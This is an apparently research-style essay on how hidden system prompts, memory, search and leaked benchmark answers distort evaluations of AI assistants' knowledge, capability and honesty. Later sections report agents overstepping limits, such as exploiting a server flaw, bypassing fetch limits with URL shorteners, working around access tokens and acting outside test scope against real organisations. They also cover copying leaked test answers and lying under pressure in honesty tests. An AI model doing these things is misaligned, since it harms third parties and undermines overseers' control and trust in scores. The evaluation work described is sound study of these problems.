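An evaluator who owns a website can check a provider's log against the web server's own log, which can record every request for a page. Suppose the evaluator publishes a page about an invented company, Varnholt Optics, and asks an assistant to name the founder. If a request from the provider reaches the server a few seconds later but the provider's log is empty, the provider's log is very probably incomplete.

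If no request arrives, we learn much less, because the assistant may not have searched or may have read a stored copy. OpenAI's search tool can work entirely from stored pages. It uses live access unless the caller turns it off, but an old version of the tool ignores that setting. Even with live access, a search engine may supply text that it collected on an earlier visit.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by changing the page slightly for each request. The server could give the same pair of binoculars a new eight-digit catalogue number each time and record which request received which number. If the assistant later gives the number 48172093, the evaluator can look up when that copy left the server, whether it was three seconds or three weeks ago. Since the assistant is very unlikely to guess the number, a correct one also shows that its answer depended on the page.

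A request alone does not show that the model read the page, because the software may have fetched it and then filtered out its text. The request may also have come from a search engine or a program collecting training data that happened to visit at the same time. Giving the page a long random address and revealing it only to the assistant rules out most other visitors, but this tests whether the assistant can open a page, not whether it can find one. A search can find the page only if a search engine has already visited it, so a stored copy probably exists.

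Server records cover only the evaluator's own pages, so they can't show whether an assistant read, for example, Al Jazeera's report on the Euro 2024 final. The score an assistant gives may not have come from a web page, since OpenAI's search tool also draws on live data feeds for sport, weather and finance. These feeds appear in the list of sources under labels such as "oai-sports", but only if the caller has requested the list.

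## Hidden context in consumer products

Consumer apps add a good deal of text to conversations, and this text never appears in a search log. Even with search switched off, an evaluator can therefore mistake supplied text for parametric knowledge. An evaluator can also wrongly conclude that the model lacks knowledge, because the added text includes instructions to withhold things the model could say.

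### Facts and rules in the system prompt

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) shows how much information a system prompt can give a model. The version of 9 November 2026 puts Haiku's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2025 but also describes much later events. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. If an evaluator asks the app about the suspension with search off, Haiku can answer correctly from the prompt. The evaluator might conclude that Haiku's training data runs about a year and a half past the stated cutoff.

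The same prompt includes the result of the November 2024 US presidential election. The election took place before the cutoff, so Haiku probably also learned the result in training, and a correct answer in the app could come from either source. To find out whether Haiku did learn it in training, the evaluator has to ask through the API.

Other parts of the prompt conceal knowledge. When asked about medicine for a child, Haiku must not give any dose, even one it remembers, unless the product's label is in the conversation. With search off and no label, it should decline, which looks the same as not knowing. A prompt can also make a model answer wrongly when it could have answered correctly. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with some system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows are false. An evaluator who couldn't see such a prompt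 would probably mistake the false claim for a gap in the model's knowledge.

Some text arrives only later in the conversation. Haiku's prompt lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send, for instance when a classifier (a program that sorts messages by type) flags what the user wrote. Anthropic adds the reminder for long conversations to the end of the user's message, so the fiftieth question in a session may reach the model with instructions that the first one didn't have.

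### Date and location

Haiku's prompt has a slot for the current date and time. If a user asks how many years ago Spain won Euro 2024, the year 2024 can come from the weights and today's date from the prompt. A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore not evidence of recent training data. An evaluator also can't learn much by asking the app for its cutoff, since the model can repeat the date in the prompt.

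Location is harder to notice. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying FAQ, Gemini always collects location data. By default, it uses the general area of the user's IP address, or the home or work address in their Google account. Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chat service, can include the user's nearest city in the instructions it sends to the model, but only if the user turns this on.

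Sometimes the effect is obvious. In November 2024 Willison typed only "weather" into ChatGPT and got a forecast for Half Moon Bay, California. The effect is harder to notice if an evaluator in Manchester asks at what age people can buy alcohol and the assistant answers 18. The evaluator might infer that the model learned mostly from British sources, even though the same model would have told a colleague in Chicago 21.

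### Memories and connected files

Memories of the evaluator's own earlier tests are the most likely to spoil a new one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual plans, and Claude saves topics during a chat. If an evaluator uploads the document about the invented company Varnholt Optics on Monday and asks for the founder's name in a new chat on Tuesday, Claude may answer "Ines Madaki" with no document and no web search. Deleting Monday's chat wouldn't prevent this, because the memory entries would remain. OpenAI gives a similar warning about saved memories in ChatGPT.

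Users can see some of the personal context that an assistant draws on. When Claude searches past chats, the search appears as a tool call, with links to the chats it used. ChatGPT's Sources panel may be incomplete, and it disappears when a user shares a conversation through a link, so a second evaluator who checks the shared transcript can't see which memories contributed to it. Google says only that Gemini "will try to" mention the personal information it used.

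Connected files create the same problem. Gemini users can connect Gmail, Google Drive, Google Photos and their search and YouTube histories. An evaluator who keeps the answer key in a connected Drive folder may be giving Gemini the answers. Google warns that Gemini's responses may take days to reflect the deletion of data from a connected app.

### Instructions for using tools

A model may search because the product's instructions call for it, so a search doesn't necessarily show that the model recognised a gap in its knowledge. For example, Haiku's prompt tells it to look up the label whenever someone asks about a medicine for a child and search is available, however well it remembers the dose.

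An assistant may not search even when asked about current events. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic ran more than 600 test prompts to see whether election questions triggered a search.

When a user doesn't notice that an assistant has searched the web, the results can also look invented. In *Grounding ChatGPT etc by disabling Web Search* (2025), Durner warned that ChatGPT might add facts from the web to its summary of an uploaded document. Someone who compared the summary with the document would probably think the model had made those facts up.

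### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison's *Grok* (2025) reports reproducing this on the first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requested a one-word answer. The visible record showed a web search for Musk's stance and a search of Musk's posts on X, which together returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok answered "Israel".

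Without that record, an evaluator might have attributed the answer to training, or to a secret instruction to agree with Musk. Willison found no such instruction. The system prompt that Grok recited on request instructed it to find sources representing all sides of a controversy, and the instructions for its search tool didn't mention Musk either. A recited prompt may be incomplete, but xAI's account, published on 15 July, also attributed the behaviour to the model's reasoning. Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had built it, so it searched for what Musk or the company had said.

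On this account, the answer had several sources. The system prompt introduced the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. The link between xAI and Musk probably came from the weights, and Musk's opinion came from the search. Small changes affected the result. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison with a table.

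xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that the updated prompt also mentioned a coming fix to the underlying model. That suggests the tendency was still in the weights. A test of the app in late July might have found no trace of it, while the same model under a different prompt might still have searched for Musk's views.

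### Why the app and the API can disagree

Developers sometimes use an app's prompt to correct faults in a model. In its safety assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the models had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by updating the prompt on claude.ai, and planned to work on the training of later models. API callers who don't write similar instructions may still see these weaker responses.

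Results from one app may not apply to another app from the same company. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes prompts for its consumer chat apps but not for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, which does office tasks.

The search tools can also differ. Durner reported in 2025 that search through OpenAI's API drew on fewer sites than search in ChatGPT and seemed to leave out LinkedIn. An evaluator who asked both about a little-known engineer might get an answer only from ChatGPT and wrongly credit its model with a better memory.

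Routing and model switching make it harder to know which weights produced an answer. ChatGPT can change models partway through a session, as described earlier, and Google mentions in its privacy pages that it is working on routing requests to the models best suited to them. Claude users can switch models during a conversation, and Haiku's prompt includes a note that earlier messages giving a different model name or cutoff may be accurate.

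### Changes between one test and the next

An app's answers can change while its model stays the same. In Anthropic's published prompt history, Haiku's prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the company's latest models on 23 October 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Both versions identify Haiku by the same dated name, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. An evaluator who asked about Anthropic's newest models on both dates would probably have got different answers and might have suspected new training. The evaluator could find the prompt change in the published history, but most products have no such record.

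Researchers have developed ways to detect changes from outside. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set comes from a reference, such as a model's published weights or last month's version of an API, and the other comes from the API today. Their best test measures the similarity *k* of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If *y* and *y′* are answers from the reference and *z* and *z′* are answers from the API, the test estimates

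$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many pairs and MMD for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose answers within each set match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at only 14. The result is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. To check whether 12 could be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and see how often the result is as large.

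In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and ten answers to each. The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting two kinds of change, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money) and watermarking (marking the text so that software can recognise it). It was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization. It could also detect extra training on an unrelated subject. After a model had trained on computer code for only 42 steps, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

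The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At the 5% false-alarm rate of the simulations, the test would have flagged one or two by chance alone.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a cheaper signal, the probabilities a model assigns to a single token. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which makes random variation an unlikely explanation. They concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, but they couldn't confirm most of these independently, and some may have been harmless changes in hardware or software.

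A provider may also change only some of its answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. A small sample could easily miss this substitution. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make frequent checks affordable for users with no special access.

Applying these methods to a consumer app would be harder. The evaluator would need hundreds of fresh chats and usually couldn't get token probabilities. A positive result could reflect a new model, an edited prompt, a new memory or just a different date in the input. The evaluator can narrow this down by putting the same questions to a dated model version through the API on the same day. If only the app's answers have changed, the cause is probably in the product or its choice of model.

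### Controls and how they fail

A product change can stop an evaluation control from working, as happened with ChatGPT's temporary chats. OpenAI told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that these chats wouldn't use memory. Zahn's *ChatGPT* (2026) traces a change in that rule to release notes of 27 and 28 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users must now select "Unpersonalized" before the first message to keep memories out. An evaluator who repeats an older test without checking that setting may be running it with personalisation on.

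Claude and Gemini have their own controls for a single chat:

| Product | How to turn personalisation off | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Start a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" | In rare, high-risk situations, safety features may still use earlier chats |
| Claude | Turn off "Memory" in the "+" menu before the first message | Later chats can still find this one by searching |
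| Gemini | Turn off "Personal Intelligence" in the tools menu | It is on again in the next chat, which may draw on this one |

Gemini also lets users regenerate a personalised answer with "Try without personalization". This gives a quick paired comparison.

Using incognito chats to exclude memories from an evaluation can also make the assistant less capable. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, for people with the new Claude app experience, these chats open in the previous experience, where Claude can't create files or run code.

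A new account starts without memories, but if memory is on by default, only its first chat is sure to be free of them. Companies also release features gradually, so two new accounts may not get the same product. To keep location constant, an evaluator can name a city in every question. This is more dependable than using a VPN, which makes internet traffic appear to come from another place, because ChatGPT may also use a location saved in memory and Gemini may use the home address in the account.

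Repeated runs help detect intermittent behaviour. If Grok had searched for Musk's views in one chat out of five, an evaluator running ten chats would have had an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of never seeing it. But repetition can't reveal the influence of a system prompt that is present in every run.

Asking the assistant not to search is the weakest control. In 2025, Durner named ChatGPT's web tools in a question, told it not to use them, and got an answer without web sources. But the tools were still available, and the model could have used them anyway. An OpenAI employee told Durner that users could turn search off in the settings or build a custom version of ChatGPT without it. Both are safer than a request, but a custom version may have different instructions from the ordinary app.

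Since none of these controls is complete, the evaluator should record the full conversation, the account's plan, the location settings and a copy of any prompt the company publishes that day, along with the basic configuration of each run.

### What providers withhold

Providers withhold hidden text partly for security. Haiku's prompt includes an instruction not to explain which cues led to a refusal on child-safety grounds, because describing the boundary teaches people how to get around it. Providers presumably also want to keep competitors from copying prompts that took months to refine. Memories and connected emails are private, so a provider can't simply open them to outsiders.

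The argument for disclosure is that without it, outsiders can't tell which system an evaluation describes. *Silent Updates* (2026) argues that the system named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers use, which makes published evaluations weaker evidence about deployed products.

Most of the objections to publishing hidden text are much weaker against showing it to an auditor in confidence. A provider could give auditors the full input for their own test accounts, along with a dated list of changes to models and prompts. That would expose no other user's data and give attackers little help.

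Voluntary publication has already proved unreliable in at least one case. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but when it blamed a line in the prompt for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Willison couldn't find that line in the published history. xAI's staff were updating the history by hand, so he recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

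## How retrieval distorts capability scores

Search can raise the score of a whole test, because many tests are on the web with their answers, whereas hidden text in an app usually changes a few answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% without the web and 38.6% with it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions by experts in many fields. Some of those 13 points presumably came from facts that Grok looked up, as a human expert might. Others may have come from pages that list the exam's questions and answers.

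*Search-time contamination* occurs when an agent retrieves pages derived from a test while taking it. In ordinary contamination, a developer has trained the model on the test questions, so the answers are in the weights. Search-time contamination can help even a model whose training data contained nothing from the test. BrowseComp has nearly the reverse problem, because memory inflates a score meant to measure search.

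### Test answers on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* after finding that search agents were retrieving pages from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In May and June 2025 they gave three of Perplexity's agents the questions from HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question whenever an agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the test's name in its address.

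The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face have restricted access, but other users had uploaded copies that anyone could open. In one case, the agent Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in one of these copies, and gave that answer instead.

The agents retrieved flagged pages for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions. Han and colleagues summarise this as roughly 3%, which is right for HLE but too high for SimpleQA. The program also flagged pages crudely, by their addresses. For HLE it looked for "hle", so it would miss a copy called "humanitys-last-exam" and flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address.

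Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the flagged HLE questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro more than 10 points. The flagged GPQA questions showed no such advantage. Because the flagged questions may have been easier or harder than the others to begin with, the researchers retested the agents on them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Blocking the site also revealed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that the comparison between different questions had hidden.

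This applies the removal test to a whole website. It is much better evidence than the first comparison because it uses the same questions both times. But the effect on the overall score is small. Even if the 15% means percentage points, leaks on 3.4% of the questions would add only about half a point to an HLE score. That could change which model ranks first when scores are close, but it would explain little of a gain as large as Grok's.

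Test answers may also be on other sites. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, though they stayed well above the scores without search. Newer pages seem to have helped, and some of them may have copied or discussed the questions. But Perplexity's date filter can fail when a page has no recorded date, so it's uncertain exactly which pages it removed.

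Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these experiments. The researchers suspected that the companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, the protection was accidental and didn't cover other sites.

### Three kinds of leak in medical tests

Wang and colleagues looked for leaks in six sets of questions on medicine and related sciences. Medical exam questions circulate on revision sites, flashcard sites and forums, so agents are unusually likely to come across them. Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, because its logs show every query, page and reasoning step. The researchers distinguish three kinds of leak:

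- *Benchmark metadata leakage* means that the search results include an address that suggests a test or an exam site. A program compares each address with a list of patterns, such as Hugging Face datasets, the flashcard site Quizlet and the name of the test.
- *Question-context leakage* means that a page the agent opens contains the wording of the question, or its source article, without the answer. A program finds the longest run of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
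- *Explicit answer leakage* means that an opened page contains both the question and its answer. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, makes this judgement. Its instructions tell it to reject pages about merely similar cases, for instance with a patient of a different age.

The answer detector seems fairly reliable. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, human checkers agreed with about 95% of its findings. On Medbullets, another set of exam questions, it caught 83% of the leaks that people had found, but that figure is based on very few cases. The address patterns are much looser. They include the words "test" and "question", which can easily appear in the address of an ordinary page, such as one about blood tests.

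The table shows how often Tongyi opened a page containing the answer, and its accuracy with search off and on. The last two columns split the search-on results by whether any search result matched the address patterns.

| Question set | Answer exposed | Search off | Search on | No benchmark links | Benchmark links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
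| MMLU (medical) | 42 of 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 3 of 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

### Questions of unequal difficulty

Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. The figure appears to be the difference between Tongyi's overall HLE score, 24.83%, and its score on the HLE questions without benchmark links, 20.78%. To see what is wrong with this, it helps to write down what inflation means. If *f* is the share of questions with a leak and *a* is the agent's accuracy on them, the inflation is

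$$I = f\,(a - a^{*})$$

where $a^{*}$ is the accuracy the agent would have had on the same questions without the leak. A single run can't measure $a^{*}$. Wang and colleagues assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which amounts to replacing $a^{*}$ with the agent's accuracy on the other questions.

On MedQA this assumption gives an odd result, an inflation of −1.5 points, because Tongyi scored 88.03% on the 401 questions with benchmark links and 92.78% on the rest. The links may have distracted the agent a little, but more likely the questions with links were harder. An agent searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across a matching address. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark links alone don't show that an agent benefited.

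Exposed answers also can't fully explain the HLE figure of 4%. Tongyi opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, and got all three right. If it had got all three wrong without the leaks, its score would have been only 2.0 points lower. The other two points come from questions where a search result had a suspicious address but the agent never opened a page with the answer.

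For MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 4% may well be too low. Tongyi retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right on about 95% of those and 85% of the others, so if the two groups are equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 points. If Tongyi would otherwise have done only as well on the leaked questions as it did on the whole set without search, the leaks added 5.4 points. Search raised the score by 14.9 points, so leaks may account for between a sixth and just over a third of the gain. Both estimates are rough because they take $a^{*}$ from other questions. Rerunning the leaked questions with the pages containing the answers blocked would give a much better estimate.

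Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's tentative answers just before and just after it saw an exposed answer. On MedQA, the share that were correct rose from 8% to 90%. An advantage of this comparison is that it follows the same question over time, but the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet offered an answer. Tongyi answers 89% of MedQA questions correctly without search, so it surely knew many of these answers before the leak and had not yet written them down.

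Finding a leaked answer online makes little difference to the score of an agent that already knows it. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% on this sample with search and 97% without. Since it missed only three questions without search, the leaks can have added at most three correct answers, ignoring chance variation between runs. The same leaks could have added dozens of percentage points to the score of a model that knew less medicine.

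### Blocklists and re-runs

The simplest remedy is a *blocklist*, which stops the search tool from returning particular sites or pages, but it is hard to know which ones to block. A list of dataset and exam sites, for example, would miss a research paper in which some MedXpertQA questions appeared. A broader list removes useful pages too. Blocking all of GitHub keeps out copies of test questions, but also software documentation that an agent might reasonably consult.

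In 2026 Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because its original detection program had missed some leaks. The corrections appear in a revised system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model. An improved program flagged three more solutions by a single agent. Anthropic marked them as wrong without repeating the test, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

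The program also flagged 11 solutions by a team of agents. This time Anthropic extended its blocklist and re-ran the 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right. The team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.87 points instead of 0.24, so a correction without a re-run can remove far more than the leaks added. Even the three lost answers may not all have depended on leaks, since a team that is right about 87% of the time would typically miss one or two of any 11 questions by chance.

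Test authors often add a *canary string*, an unusual piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it. The string doesn't stop a search agent from reading the page, and it works only if every copy includes it. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA whose uploaders had removed it.

### Private questions and closed libraries

If the questions and answers were never public, an agent can't find an answer key. But outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's judgment that the questions are fair and the official answers correct. The questions may also leak through use, because an agent's queries often repeat parts of them, and an evaluator who publishes the logs so that others can check for contamination also publishes those queries.

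A fixed library, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, lets an evaluator check every document in advance. Anthropic seems to have used BrowseComp-Plus, since its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a grading prompt for it. But a fixed library goes out of date and can't test how well an agent handles the live web.

A restricted collection of sources can still contain test answers. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions. When Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is based on PubMed articles, they found leaks on most of them. Their paper gives the rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another.

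It's debatable whether the PubMedQA cases count as contamination, because the articles existed before the test and so don't derive from it. Suppose a question asks whether a certain treatment shortens hospital stays, and the agent finds the original study and reports its conclusion. In a test of research skill, that is what the agent should do. It is a shortcut only if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can interpret the data itself. Evaluators need to decide which of these skills they are measuring before they count leaks.

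### Reading the logs afterwards

Evaluators can also review the agent's *trajectory*, the record of its searches, the pages it visited and its reasoning, and remove or re-run any question where the agent found the answer. This works on the live web and catches leaks on sites nobody thought to block, as long as the record is complete. For Gemini Deep Research, for example, Wang and colleagues could see the addresses it visited and summaries of what it found, but not its queries or reasoning steps.

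The review also costs money. The researchers spent $221 on having DeepSeek check for leaked answers, compared with $384 on running Tongyi itself. A large developer has far more to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. A wider scan covered about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant after a first pass. That search was for break-ins, but a developer checking all its scores for leaked answers would also have a very large number of transcripts to review.

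### Evaluations without live internet

In October 2026 Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), access will stay off until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic suspended access for safety reasons, not to get cleaner scores.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it identified.

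Two of these behaviours also matter for contamination. A blocklist that checks only the requested address could fail if the agent uses a shortened address that redirects to the blocked page. Restricting access to a dataset may also fail if the agent will work around an access token. Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that more capable agents might get past such barriers. Running the agent on a network with no outside connection is safer than blocking a list of addresses.

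The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its tests of hacking ability, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during these tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

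A developer without live web access can test browsing on a fixed library or on stored copies of websites, but the scores won't be directly comparable with earlier scores from the open web. If an agent scores lower on the stored copies, it may have lost access to leaked answers, useful pages or both.

### When the source changes the conclusion

A company choosing an assistant for its staff needs to test the whole product, including search. But leaked test answers shouldn't count, because the company's own questions have no answer key online. An assistant that got part of its score from leaked answers will do worse at work than the company would expect from that score.

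Comparing two models' reasoning requires stricter controls. Even if both agents use the same tools, one may score higher because it reasons better or because its queries happened to lead to a revision site. Turning search off removes this problem, but the test then measures memory together with reasoning. Giving both models the necessary documents better separates reasoning from memory.

The source of an answer also matters when the knowledge is dangerous. If an assistant can explain a hazardous laboratory procedure only when search is on, a company that runs the model on its own servers can block the relevant pages, filter the answers or withdraw the search tool. It loses that control once it releases the model's weights, and any knowledge in the weights is then permanently available, including to people who have removed the model's refusals.

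Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, did about as well on other subjects, and were hard to teach it through further training. But they could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt.

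A closed-book test of a filtered model gives a fair picture of what its weights would add, but not of what a person could do with the model and a search tool. If the tool only finds pages that the person could easily have found alone, releasing the model adds less risk than releasing one that holds rare knowledge in its weights. It may still add some, since a capable agent can find and combine scattered sources faster than most people could. An evaluator deciding whether to release the weights needs both a closed-book test and a test with search, and should compare the score with search to what people achieve using an ordinary search engine.

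## How retrieval distorts measures of honesty

An assistant that repeats a false claim from a web page has made a mistake. To call the claim a lie, an evaluator has to show that the assistant believed something else, and retrieved text can change what it believes from one question to the next. For testing purposes, a model's *belief* is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. This definition doesn't settle whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

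*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the card's definition of truthfulness as "only asserting things believed to be true". A model that trusts a retrieved page and repeats its error meets this definition. But a test that counts false answers would penalize it just as much as a model that knew the right answer and gave a wrong one.

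### One wrong answer, four explanations

Suppose an assistant with search answers that Spain won the Euro 2024 final 3-1, when the score was 2-1. The evaluator also knows what the model answers closed-book and what the retrieved page contained:

| Closed-book answer | Retrieved page | Likely explanation of "3-1" |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 (right) | 2-1 (right) | A slip or a lie |
| 2-1 (right) | 3-1 (wrong) | The model followed the page over its memory |
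| 3-1 (wrong) | 2-1 (right) | The model missed or rejected the correction |
| 3-1 (wrong) | 3-1 (wrong) | An honest error |

If the model's memory and the page both gave 2-1 and the model answered 3-1, the evaluator doesn't need to know which source it used, because the answer contradicts both. This is the best starting point for an accusation of lying, but one answer isn't enough, because the model may have picked up the score of another match from the same page. The case is much stronger if the model answers 2-1 whenever someone asks neutrally with that page in its input, and 3-1 only when it has a reason to mislead.

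Honesty is harder to judge when a false page contradicts a model's correct memory. A model that remembers 2-1 but writes "3-1" after reading the page has made an honest mistake if it came to trust the page. If it still favoured 2-1 and repeated the page without comment, it has misled the user. In the conflict experiments by Luo and colleagues, models pointed out the contradiction in only about a third of their responses, so a model's silence is weak evidence of which of the two happened.

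If the page was right and the memory wrong, the model may have missed the correct score or used the remembered one despite finding it. Neither is a lie, though an answer that cites the page for 3-1 misstates what the page contains. This case may be fairly uncommon. In an August 2026 revision of the paired test, which adds GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kale had two annotators classify wrong answers that followed a search. On the older questions, they attributed 50% to 60% of the errors to a poor query, depending on the model, and 23% to 40% to poor sources. In only 11% to 17% had the model found the right information but not used it correctly. These shares are rough because Kale reports sampling 150 errors per model, but the paper's tables contain fewer than 150 errors after a search for three of the four models.

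A closed-book answer is also imperfect evidence of what a model believes. A model that answers 2-1 in half of its runs and 3-1 in the other half is guessing, so it has no belief to misrepresent.

### How MASK tests for lies

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many honesty tests really measure accuracy. Their test separates the two by giving the model one prompt with a reason to lie and other prompts that ask for its belief without that pressure. The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. A model that sincerely believes the wrong score for a match can therefore be inaccurate and still pass the honesty test.

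Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models did well on existing truthfulness tests and still lied often under pressure. Search also raises accuracy, so a higher truthfulness score with search turned on is weak evidence of greater honesty.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the test's six kinds of prompt, with more than 1,500 examples in total. Some pressure the model to misreport a well-known fact or to defend a falsehood it has already told. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. In the last kind, the system prompt privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to tell the user something else.

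Comparing *S* with *B* works only if the model had the same information both times. Suppose an evaluator asks for the model's belief closed-book, and it answers from memory that the score was 3-1. Under pressure, but with search on, it finds the correct score and reports 2-1. *S* now contradicts *B*, so the test would record a lie even though the model had only corrected itself. The reverse can happen if the model searches when stating its belief but not when under pressure, so that it gives 2-1 as its belief and then 3-1 from memory.

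The simplest remedy is to save the pages from one search and put the same text into both prompts. MASK's privately supplied facts already work much like this. The test includes no question about the model's belief in those cases, since the facts are in the prompt. Omitting the question is reasonable for an invented company's sales figures, which the model can get only from the prompt, but riskier for a fact that contradicts the model's memory, because models sometimes reject such facts.

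Tests that use saved pages also miss one way that search could hide dishonesty. A model told to defend the 3-1 score could search for "Spain 3-1 England" until it found a page that agreed. If the evaluator then asked, with that page still in the conversation, what the model believed, it might well answer 3-1 and pass the honesty test. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare the queries the model writes under pressure with those it writes when asked neutrally.

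### Stated confidence

An assistant can also mislead users about how sure they should be. A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

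$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|c_b - a_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, *n* is the total, $c_b$ is the average confidence in the bin, and $a_b$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right.

Kale asked each model for a confidence between 0 and 1 and found that ECE rose for all four when search was available. Kale concludes that search makes models systematically overconfident, but the paper's own accuracies rule this out as the full explanation. If confidence is higher than accuracy in every bin, the gaps all have the same sign, and the sum reduces to the average confidence *C* minus the overall accuracy *A*. Since confidence can't go above 1,

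$$\text{ECE} = C - A \leq 1 - A$$

GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 0.846 with search, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 0.154. Kale reports 0.27.

| Model | ECE without search | ECE with search | Most that overconfidence could produce with search |
|---|---|---|---|
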